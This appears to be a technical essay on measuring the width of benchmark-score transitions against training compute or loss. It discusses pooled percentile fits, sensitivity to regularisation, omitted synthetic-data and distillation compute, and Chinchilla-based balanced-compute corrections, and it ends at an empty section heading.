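Developers release only a few model sizes per family, and these are far apart in training compute. GPT-3 13B used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the next size up, 175B, used 13 times as much. A transition within that gap appears on a plot as one steep line segment, whether its true width is 0.2 orders of magnitude or 1.

The start of a rise is also hard to see. On a four-choice test with 250 questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. A model 5% of the way from chance to a perfect score would get about 29%, which is within the noise. The early part of the climb therefore looks flat to readers, and the rise seems to start later and more suddenly than it did.

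A pooled fit also gives too narrow a width when the largest models use a more compute-efficient recipe. Suppose an older recipe has a width of 3 OOMs and a midpoint of 10²³·⁵ FLOP, and its developer has trained models with 10²¹·⁵ and 10²²·⁵ FLOP, which score 5% and 19% of the range. Another developer then spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a recipe with an efficiency offset of 0.8 OOMs and reaches 87%, where the older recipe would have reached 68%. The sigmoid through the two largest models has a width of 2.0 OOMs, although both recipes have a width of 3. A small model from the newer recipe would reveal the problem, as PaLM 62B does for the BIG-Bench tasks, but more small models from the older recipe wouldn't.

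### A pooled sigmoid for thousands of models

According to Ruan and colleagues and later Polo and colleagues, Owen (2024) fitted one curve on compute to models from many families. In February 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues published a much larger pooled fit in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and evaluated roughly 2,000 more models themselves.

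Most of these are post-trained models. A developer trains a base model on a large body of text, then the developer or someone else adapts it, for example by training it to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues plot every adapted model at the compute of its base model, so models with the same base form vertical stacks. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries across their four time periods, all at the same x-value.

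They fit a sigmoid with a free floor and a free ceiling:

q(x) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βx)))

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise and β is the slope, which they don't allow to be negative. The curve is meant to follow the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, not the average. They therefore fit it with the pinball loss, in which a model that scores u above the curve adds 0.98u and one that scores u below adds only 0.02u.

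This puts the curve at the 98th percentile for a simple reason. Raising the curve by a tiny amount ε saves 0.98ε for every model above it and costs 0.02ε for every model below. The savings and costs balance when there are 49 models below the curve for each one above, or 2% above. Zhang and colleagues round off the corner at u = 0 to make the optimisation easier, using

loss(u) = (1/50) × ln(1 + exp(50u)) − 0.02u

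where u is now negative for models below the curve. They also add a small penalty on the parameters, which turns out to matter a great deal for the width.

Zhang and colleagues had a good reason not to use the highest score at each level of compute. One adapted version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH (a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks) and 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They don't try to establish why, but the obvious possible causes are overfitting to the benchmark and leaked answers. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if their quality stays the same.

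### How well the curve predicts later models

To test whether the relationship holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. They measured calibration error as the absolute difference between the share of models that fell below the curve and the 98% that should have. On the later models, this error averaged 2.2 percentage points across compute ranges, tasks and splits.

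The small calibration error is weak evidence of a good fit, because a curve drawn so high that no model ever reached it would have an error of exactly 2 points. In many of the compute ranges, the fitted curve does lie above all the later models. The pinball loss is a better test because it also penalises curves that are too high. On later models it averages 0.00493 for the sigmoid and 0.00623 for a constant that ignores compute, so knowing the compute cuts the loss by about a fifth. A step function does almost as well as the sigmoid, at 0.00500, and a more flexible rising curve does equally well, at 0.00492. Compute clearly helps to predict the best scores, but these data barely distinguish between the curve shapes, and the width depends on the shape.

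Tasks also differ in a way the average does not show. *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*, an unsigned reanalysis of the released data, lists how many later models beat the earlier curve, when about 2% of them should.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Later models above the earlier curve |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.4% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.5% |
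| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.6% |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 0.8% |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 2.6% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 4.8% |

Later models beat the curve too often on mathematics in all three splits. On IFEval, the excess comes mostly from the first split and is gone by the third. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, the difference between the stable and moving tasks mostly disappeared, so the difference seems to be related to time. Better training may not be the cause, since leaked test questions or a change in which families people submitted to the leaderboard could produce the same pattern.

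Using the newly evaluated models, Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics boundary had risen mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general improvement at low compute. Comparing an old small model with a new large one would therefore make mathematics performance appear to rise over too narrow a range of compute.

A related fit uses parameter count in place of compute and lets the 98th percentile change over time. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it estimates an attainable mathematics score of 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. The slope on log size also triples, from 0.25 to 0.76, so a sideways shift wouldn't align the early and late curves. However, parameter count doesn't include training tokens, and newer models of a given size have usually been trained on more of them. Some of the gain would therefore appear as extra compute on a compute axis.

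### A width that depends on the penalty

Zhang and colleagues report predicted scores but not the slopes needed to calculate widths. Another page of the reanalysis, *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression at quantile τ=0.98*, gives the BBH slope for several strengths of the penalty. The penalty is proportional to β², so it pulls the slope towards zero, and its published strength is 0.001. The widths below are 4.39 divided by the slope.

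| Penalty strength | Slope on BBH | Width (OOMs) | Largest change in six predicted scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.759 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.631 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 (published) | 0.366 | 12.0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.227 | 19.4 | 0.6 |

The last column compares the scores predicted on all six benchmarks at 10²⁴ FLOP with those from the published setting. The predicted scores hardly change, while the width changes from 2.5 OOMs to 12, or from a factor of about 300 in compute to a factor of a trillion. The models span less than five OOMs, so the 12-OOM figure mostly describes parts of the curve where there are no data.

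The free floor and ceiling make this possible. At its midpoint, a sigmoid of height L rises by βL/4 per OOM. With β = 0.366 and L = 1, that is 9 percentage points per OOM. A sigmoid with β = 1.759 has the same midpoint slope if L is only 0.21. The two curves are nearly the same line over a short stretch around the midpoint, but differ greatly farther away. A fit can distinguish them only if the data show the curve levelling off at both ends.

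The paper's formula also differs from its released code. The formula adds the penalty to the sum of the losses, whereas the code adds it to their mean. Because the fit includes 3,663 models, the penalty is 3,663 times stronger in the code. Anyone who implemented the printed formula with a penalty on β² would probably get a width close to 2.5 OOMs, not 12. The predicted scores, which were the goal of Zhang and colleagues, would still be fine. But neither width should go into a table of transition widths without a warning.

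### The best models and the average model

The 98th-percentile curve is meant to estimate what a well-executed project could achieve with a given budget, while a curve through the average or the median describes what people typically achieved. A third page of the reanalysis, *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, repeats the fits for the median. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the median curve for MATH Level 5 is at 21%, 33 points below the 98th percentile. On GPQA the gap is 11 points.

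The choice also affects the width, in a way that favours percentiles. Suppose again that all families have the same slope and that their offsets are unrelated to compute, with a standard deviation of s OOMs. Averaging scores flattens the curve. Taking a percentile doesn't, because at any fixed x a model's score rises with its offset, so the model at the 98th percentile of offsets is also at the 98th percentile of scores. For normally distributed offsets, that model is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the percentile curve is

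q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x + 2.05s − m)))

The scatter shifts this curve left by 2.05s without changing its slope, and it doesn't shift a median curve. So when scatter is the only problem, a pooled percentile fit, unlike a pooled average, recovers the width within a family.

However, a trend in efficiency biases percentile curves just as much as averages. Percentile curves are also sensitive to changes in the scatter. If s grows by 0.1 OOMs for every OOM of compute, the slope of the 98th-percentile curve rises by a factor of 1.2, and a true width of 3 OOMs is measured as 2.5. Such changes are quite likely in leaderboard data. Hundreds of people have adapted Llama 3 8B, but the leaderboard has only a few dozen versions of Llama 3 70B. The top 2% of 26 models amounts to half a model, so the 98th-percentile estimate at high compute depends on very few projects and on the assumed sigmoid shape.

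Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model trained with more compute sometimes scores lower than one trained with less. Such reversals are rarer along the upper edge of the post-trained scores. They conclude that extra compute raises the best post-trained score more reliably than it raises the base model's score.

The frequency of reversals depends on the scatter in efficiency. If neighbours on the compute axis are d OOMs apart and have independent, normally distributed offsets with standard deviation s, the model with more compute does worse when its offset is at least d lower than its neighbour's. This has probability Φ(−d/(s√2)). If, hypothetically, the reversal rate were 30% for base models and 5% for the upper edge, s would be about 1.35d for base models and 0.43d for the upper edge. With equal spacing, the upper edge would then have about a third of the base models' scatter.

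Selection alone would make reversals rarer along the upper edge, because a base model contributes a single score, lucky or unlucky, while the upper edge reflects only the better results from dozens of attempts. Post-training may also make up for weaknesses in a base model, such as unfamiliarity with the answer format. There is less to gain on MMLU-Pro, where base models are already fairly close to the post-trained boundary, than on MATH and IFEval, where they are far below it. Mixing base and post-trained models in one plot therefore adds a lot of scatter on MATH and IFEval and much less on MMLU-Pro.

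### Compute against other predictors

Other measures might predict scores better than compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on 38 models from the same leaderboard. Two methods use a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure is either PC-1, a single number that captures as much of the variation across benchmarks as possible, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

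They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the earlier groups and predicted the next. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points for frontier models only. These are models that no earlier model had beaten, when the input was date, or that no model trained with less compute had beaten, when the input was compute.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
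|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best. The direct fit on compute was middling, and the fit on compute through Elo was much worse. Each test has very few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence. The 11.9-point error also comes from adjusted rather than raw compute. To allow for models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, they replace each model's compute with the smallest amount that should give the same training loss.

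In a second test they predicted all the later models, not only those at the frontier, and took each model's capability measure as known. The error was 6.8 points with PC-1, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. Ruan and colleagues also found capability scores more accurate than raw compute. Release date is the worst predictor across all models because developers release small, weak models every month. It works well at the frontier, probably because it reflects both growing budgets and better recipes.

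A sigmoid fitted to release dates has a width in years, which can't be converted into the width for a single training recipe. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a three-year transition spans 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute, but efficiency gains during those years also helped raise the scores. The fit therefore measures the width for a field whose recipes were changing.

The sigmoids in this backtest also can't supply comparable widths because Pimpale and colleagues fix the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, although guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test. If two models one OOM apart score 30% and 45%, the sigmoid through these scores is 6.8 OOMs wide with a floor of zero, but 2.7 OOMs wide with a floor of 25%. The wrong floor may have little effect on forecasts near the observed scores, but it more than doubles the width in this example.

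### Compute that the axis leaves out

The compute figures so far cover one training run per base model. A modern model may also learn from text that another model wrote, from a larger model's predictions, or through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and learns from their scores. The usual 6ND figure doesn't include the computation behind these extra steps.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, do add it for one kind of synthetic text. They had a language model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, question lists or mathematical explanations, and trained new models on mixtures of original and rewritten text. Their formula for the total compute is

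C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriting model and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The 4 comes from two forward passes at 2 operations per parameter, one to read the original token and one to write the new one.

For Roberts and colleagues' largest model, rewriting adds about 1.6% to the 6ND figure. The model has 22 billion parameters, the rewriter has 1.7 billion, and 32% of the training tokens are rewrites. The 1.6% doesn't include training the rewriter, which took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times the new model's training compute. Adding all of it would move the new model 1.08 OOMs to the right. Roberts and colleagues leave it out because the rewriter already existed, which makes sense for a developer's own compute budget. An estimate of all the computation that the model's abilities depend on should include some share of it, though there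 is no obvious way to divide it among everyone who uses the rewriter.

The benefit can be large. At 10²² FLOP they trained four models with the same size and number of tokens but different shares of rewrites, so all four are at the same place on a 6ND axis. Going from no rewrites to only rewrites cut the prediction error on code answers from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, and on mathematics answers from 1.33 to 0.80. These are errors in predicting the correct answer's text, so they don't convert directly into accuracy, but they show that a model can gain from another model's training without moving along the axis. Synthetic text may explain part of Phi-2's lead over Pythia 12B in the same way.

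Leaving out the rewriting compute changes the measured width if it affects some model sizes more than others. If the rewriter is always the same size as the model being trained and R stays fixed, rewriting adds the same percentage of compute at every size, so counting it shifts the whole curve by at most 0.22 OOMs without changing its shape. If a whole family uses one rewriter, the omission leaves out a larger share of the smaller models' compute. For example, a family might range from 170 million to 17 billion parameters, with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters and half of its text rewritten by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Counting the rewriting moves the smallest model 0.64 OOMs to the right and the largest only 0.01. The family covers 4 OOMs on the 6ND axis but about 3.4 in total compute, so leaving out the rewriting makes a transition across that range look about 18% too wide.

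In practice, R may not stay fixed either. Roberts and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewrites for general web text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. A developer who follows this estimate changes the recipe while scaling up.

The 6ND estimate also leaves out the compute used in distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's predictions. This mostly affects models at the small end. If the larger model has ten times as many parameters, running it over every training token takes 20ND, more than three times the small model's own 6ND. Counting this would move the small model 0.64 OOMs to the right, even before adding the compute used to train the larger model. Google distilled the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2 but trained the 27B size in the usual way, and all three are in Zhang and colleagues' data. A curve fitted to them on the 6ND axis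 would be too wide.

Reinforcement learning could have the opposite effect if developers use the most compute on it for their largest models. Suppose two base models are one OOM apart, and only the larger one then gets reinforcement learning, which uses as much compute as training its base model did. The models are now 1.3 OOMs apart in total compute, so a width measured on base-model compute is too narrow by a factor of 1.3. Zhang and colleagues count only the base model's compute, and Pimpale and colleagues leave out both post-training and the compute a model uses when it answers. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning especially well because a program can check many of the answers, so some of the rise in the mathematics boundary at high compute may come from training compute that the axis leaves out.

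## Placing models by predicted loss instead of raw compute

Gopher and Chinchilla have almost the same position on a raw compute axis, despite their different balance of parameters and tokens. The earliest correction for such differences keeps the compute axis but moves the models along it. An analyst uses a scaling law to predict each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then calculates how much compute a run with the best balance of the two would need to reach that loss. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted compute this way for their backtest.

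### From parameters and tokens to balanced compute

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised the losses of their training runs with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 N^(−0.34) + 410.7 D^(−0.28)

where L is the loss per token. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, R. One is the cost of having too few parameters, and the other is the cost of training on too little text.

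For GPT-3 (N = 1.75 × 10¹¹, D = 3 × 10¹¹), the reducible loss is R = 0.061 + 0.251 = 0.312, and four-fifths of it comes from limited training data. For Chinchilla, R = 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.247.

To convert R into compute, suppose a developer makes the model 1% bigger and cuts the text by 1%, which leaves 6ND unchanged. The size term falls by 0.34% of itself and the data term rises by 0.28% of itself. The split is optimal when these changes cancel, which happens when the size term is 0.28/0.62 = 45% of R and the data term is the other 55%. GPT-3's R of 0.312 then divides into 0.141 and 0.171, and solving each term gives

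N = (406.4/0.141)^(1/0.34) ≈ 15 billion parameters

D = (410.7/0.171)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

Such a run would take 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the compute OpenAI used. This moves GPT-3 0.47 OOMs to the left, while Chinchilla moves only 0.08, to 4.9 × 10²³. Balanced compute is proportional to R^(−6.5), where 6.5 is 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, so each additional OOM of balanced compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%.

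The table gives the balanced compute of six models. Its last column uses a corrected formula from a later replication, explained below.

| Model | Raw compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Balanced compute, original formula | Balanced compute, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
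| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The correction appears at first to work very well on MMLU, because it makes the two width estimates nearly agree. The sigmoid through GPT-3 and Chinchilla widens from 0.9 OOMs on raw compute to 2.2 OOMs on balanced compute, and the one through the smallest and largest LLaMA models narrows from 2.7 to 2.5.

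Adding Gopher shows that this agreement is mostly luck. GPT-3 and Gopher are only 0.08 OOMs apart in balanced compute but score 43.9% and 60.0%, so a sigmoid through them is only 0.4 OOMs wide. Gopher and Chinchilla are 0.58 OOMs apart and score 60.0% and 67.6%, which gives a width of 6.3 OOMs. The 2.2-OOM width fitted to GPT-3 and Chinchilla blends these two widths. Most of the score increase from GPT-3 to Chinchilla occurs between GPT-3 and Gopher, whose predicted losses are almost the same.

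The correction can also make a transition look sharper. On Word in Context, the apparent threshold lies between Chinchilla and PaLM. PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so the correction moves it far to the left. This shrinks the gap between the two models from 0.63 OOMs to 0.15 with the original formula, or to 0.40 with the replication's.

### How far to trust the formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data from their published plots and fitted the same kind of formula again. The original coefficients fit the reconstructed data poorly. They also imply that a balanced run with Chinchilla's loss would use about 90 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods led them to build Chinchilla with 20. The new fit is

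L = 1.8172 + 482.01 N^(−0.3478) + 2085.43 D^(−0.3658)

and agrees with the 20-to-1 rule. With these coefficients Chinchilla stays where it was and GPT-3 moves 0.22 OOMs instead of 0.47. The MMLU width through the pair becomes 1.6 OOMs, and the LLaMA width becomes 3.0. So replacing one published set of coefficients with another undoes much of the apparent agreement.

The 20-to-1 rule seems more robust than the coefficients. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind the original analysis, and the main results held even with sizeable errors. But placing GPT-3 or PaLM by predicted loss requires knowing both the best ratio and how much a model's loss rises when its ratio is far from the best one, which depends on all the exponents and coefficients.

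Those numbers are hard to estimate precisely from small runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other coefficients that fit at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the alternative fits gave estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused some of this spread, but better optimisation doesn't remove all of it. In a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

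These are the most extreme fits they could find, so a typical error should be smaller. An error that shifts every model by the same amount also doesn't affect the width. Still, the extrapolation distance is realistic, since the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-3's.

### Finnveden's extrapolations, 2020 to 2023

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects three posts that predict benchmark scores from loss and check the predictions as new models appear. The posts are a rare example of an analyst fitting sigmoids to one model family and then adding others.

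Finnveden's 2020 post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, uses only the eight GPT-3 models. Finnveden sorted their benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores between chance and a guessed maximum, and plotted them against the logarithm of GPT-3's measured validation loss. He fitted most categories with a sigmoid running from 0% to 100%, then converted loss into compute using a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues. He judged that near-perfect scores would take at least about 3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that 5 or 6 would more likely than not be enough.

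Finnveden chose loss over model size because the small GPT-3 models, which saw as much text as the largest, look unusually good for their size. A curve fitted against size would therefore understate how much performance improves when model size and training data grow together. Finnveden says the method assumes that a small model trained on a lot of text and a big model trained on less text should do equally well on benchmarks if their losses are equal.

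The 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, adds PaLM without refitting the sigmoids. PaLM was above the curve on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, and on the curve for common sense and reading. It was below the curve on question answering, sentence completion and Winograd tasks (which ask what a pronoun refers to). The average across categories was almost exactly on trend.

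That is a good result for a forecast, but weak evidence that different families fall on one curve on this axis. Finnveden expected two years of better algorithms to lift PaLM above a GPT-3 trend, and so found the average slightly disappointing. The horizontal positions aren't quite comparable either. GPT-3's positions come from measured losses, but Google didn't publish PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data. GPT-3 had done slightly worse than the scaling law predicted, which put it further left than its compute would suggest. The step from GPT-3 to PaLM therefore looks longer on the plot than the step from the next smaller model to GPT-3, although it is shorter in log compute.

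In 2023 Finnveden switched to the Chinchilla formula and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2's size and data came from a press leak, and plausible values for its balanced compute ranged from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2 was slightly above the average trend at one end of this range and slightly below it at the other. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC (grade-school science questions), matched it on HellaSwag (everyday common sense), and fell short on WinoGrande (a harder Winograd test) and DROP (reading combined with arithmetic). Its average was again on trend, assuming that its compute matched an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that OpenAI had balanced size and data.

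### Why the new law brought the forecasts forward

The fitted curves relate scores to loss, and a scaling law gives the compute needed to reach each loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to reach the same loss with less compute, so switching from Kaplan's scaling laws to Chinchilla's made the predicted progress faster, even before any new model was added.

In the 2020 projection, the number of training tokens grows as N^0.74, where N is the parameter count. With 100 times GPT-3's compute, that rule gives a model with 2.5 trillion parameters trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. By the original Chinchilla formula, its reducible loss is 0.170. A balanced run could reach the same loss with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times GPT-3's compute. Any benchmark score associated with this loss would therefore take 0.75 orders of magnitude less compute to reach than under the 2020 rule.

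GPT-3's own imbalance accounts for 0.47 OOMs of that saving and shifts the model left by that amount. The remaining 0.28 OOMs narrow the transition from 2 OOMs on the old axis to 1.72 on the new one, because the old rule gets less efficient as the budget grows. One reader of the PaLM post estimated by eye that the new law would cut the compute needed to match a 10²⁷ FLOP run by a factor of 100. Finnveden replied that this was too much, since the 2020 projection already had data growing faster than under Kaplan and colleagues' compute-optimal rule.

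### The small GPT-3 models

Entering each GPT-3 model's N and D into the formula would place the family on the new axis, but Finnveden thought the predicted loss would be too low for the small models. The formula was fitted to runs whose learning-rate schedules matched their length, and the small GPT-3 models probably lacked the right settings to benefit fully from 300 billion tokens.

Finnveden therefore used Kaplan's law to find, for each GPT-3 model, the smallest combination of parameters and tokens that should reach its measured loss, and put these numbers into the Chinchilla formula in place of the real ones. This method and the direct one agree near 10²¹·⁵ FLOP. They differ by a factor of about 4 (0.6 OOMs) for the smallest models and about 1.6 (0.2 OOMs) for GPT-3 itself. The choice of method changes the span of the whole family, which is roughly 3 OOMs, by 0.4 OOMs if the two differences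 go in the same direction and by 0.8 if they go in opposite directions.

Even when the direct method is right, it doesn't slide a fixed-token family sideways as a block. For a family with constant D, each extra OOM of model size adds

(0.62/0.28) × (size term / R)

When a model grows but its training data stays fixed, the effect of one extra OOM of compute on predicted loss can be expressed in OOMs of balanced compute. The figure is 1 for a balanced model. It is about 1.6 for the smallest GPT-3 model, which was trained on far more text than a balanced model of its size, and only 0.43 for the largest, which was trained on far less. The distance between GPT-3 13B and GPT-3 175B therefore shrinks from 1.13 OOMs to 0.69, and any transition between those two sizes becomes about 40% narrower. The narrower width is the better guide for a developer who plans to scale size and data together, while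 the wider one applies to a developer who will keep using 300 billion tokens.

### Differences that N and D can't express

The correction removes the effect of imbalance between model size (N) and amount of training data (D), as far as the code and coefficients allow. Two models with the same N and D always get the same position, even if their training data differ.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, shows how much models with the same N and D can differ in benchmark scores. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trained models on the top 10%. The examples came from the benchmarks' training questions, and the researchers removed text from the main data pool if it overlapped with test questions. Several of the models had 6.7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens,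 so they fall at the same point on an axis built from N and D. They differed only in which benchmark their documents had to resemble. The model whose documents resembled LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, scored 26.2% on MMLU, which is about chance, while the one whose documents resembled MMLU scored 53.0%.

Nobody trains a flagship model on such a narrow selection, but ordinary data choices also affect scores. With ten times as many tokens, a model trained on unfiltered web text scored 54.6% on MMLU, and one trained on the same pool after a standard quality filter scored 63.1%.

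A single efficiency offset for each dataset wouldn't solve the problem, because the gain depends on the benchmark. The table shows the factor by which three selection methods reduce the compute needed, compared with unfiltered text from the same pool, averaged over the range of scores. A value below 1 means that selection increased the compute needed.

| Selection method | ARC-Easy | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
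|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quality filter | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Similar to the ten test benchmarks | 10.4 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Similar to 39 other benchmarks | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The data chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks has an efficiency offset of +0.8 OOMs on ARC-Easy and −0.4 on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. The best degree of filtering changes with scale, as the best share of rewritten text does, from keeping the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP to keeping the top 30% at 10²³. The balance point isn't universal either, since these models did best with 10 to 12 tokens per parameter rather than 20.

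The gap between Phi-2 and Pythia 12B is harder to explain on the predicted-loss axis than on the raw-compute axis. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is far from balanced, so it moves to the left of Pythia 12B by 0.1 to 0.4 OOMs, depending on the coefficients, yet it scores 32 points higher on MMLU. Differences between tokenizers matter much less here. If GPT-3's tokenizer had encoded the same text in 10% fewer tokens, the formula would have moved the model by only about 0.07 OOMs. Ruan and colleagues account for factors the formula omits by inferring each family's efficiency from benchmark scores.

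### Measured loss as the axis

Measuring a model's loss should be better than predicting it, because the measurement includes the effects of the optimiser, the architecture and the learning-rate schedule. But published losses from different model families aren't directly comparable, because loss per token also depends on how much text each token holds and how easy the text is to predict. Finnveden had this problem when comparing Kaplan's losses with Chinchilla's, and concluded that there was no obvious way to translate between them.

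Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves the tokenizer problem:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.0 is 0.72 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes, and 0.64 if they average 4.5. The models must also be evaluated on the same text, because loss varies with the text. Chinchilla's ranges from 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code to 1.11 on a set of mathematics exercises.

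Using loss to estimate widths also requires measuring it very precisely. In the original Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's total loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.94, and this 3% difference corresponds to a factor of 4.6 in balanced compute. Near Chinchilla's loss, an error of 0.01 moves a model by about 0.11 OOMs, and an error of 0.05 moves it by about 0.5 OOMs. Evaluation text that happens to suit one family could easily produce an error of that size.

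### Do different families share one curve?

If benchmark scores depended only on measured loss, one curve of accuracy against loss would fit every family. An analyst could then fit that curve to all the models together and use each family's loss curve to convert it into a curve of accuracy against compute for that family.

The Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested something close to this with 53 models on each of 11 datasets. For each benchmark, it measured the bits per byte of the correct answers and fitted accuracy as a sigmoid of that loss, with a free floor and ceiling. This loss should have been more likely than general loss to put the models on one curve, because it is measured on the benchmark's own questions. But the relationship varied so much between data pools, selection methods and degrees of filtering that the study used a separate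 sigmoid for each combination of dataset and benchmark, and called this critical for accurate predictions.

The benchmark's format also affects how smoothly accuracy follows loss. On MMLU, accuracy followed loss only irregularly when models had to answer with a letter, but smoothly when the team scored the probability that the model gave to the text of each answer. A width measured on the smooth version describes a somewhat different test from the one on most leaderboards.

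In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by changing one part of the recipe at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and plotted loss on benchmark answers against loss on general text. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, had little effect, and changing the model size or optimiser settings had almost none.

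Two of their transformers, for example, have 417 million parameters each and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other from C4, a general web scrape. Both have an average loss of 3.58 on five general text collections. On benchmark answers, the average loss is 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 4.78 for the C4 model, and on MMLU it is 2.24 and 5.33. At this size, MMLU accuracy, unlike loss, would be near chance for both. Still, it is hard to see how the two could have the same MMLU transition when plotted against general loss.

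*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compares several strategies for expanding the training data at different model sizes, and all the runs fall on one curve when average accuracy on five benchmarks is plotted against validation bits per byte. For harder tasks such as mathematics problems and coding, the loss on correct answers also falls on one curve.

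The two results may be compatible. Different ways of expanding a dataset probably change its subject matter less than replacing a general web scrape with educational pages does. Shifts in opposite directions, like the gain on ARC-Easy and the drop on PIQA in the table above, can also cancel out in an average over five benchmarks. Measured loss therefore looks like a good common axis for families with similar training data, even when their architectures or their ratios of tokens to parameters differ. GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA and Phi-2 don't have similar training data, so those differences would still affect the width of a pooled curve on loss.

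Pretraining loss doesn't fully predict how well a model performs after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, and then fine-tunes the resulting models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups some did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had seen no effect from weight decay in models without fine-tuning. Two base models with matching losses can therefore perform differently after fine-tuning, which matters for leaderboards made up mostly of post-trained models.

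## Experiments that equalise training on the test task

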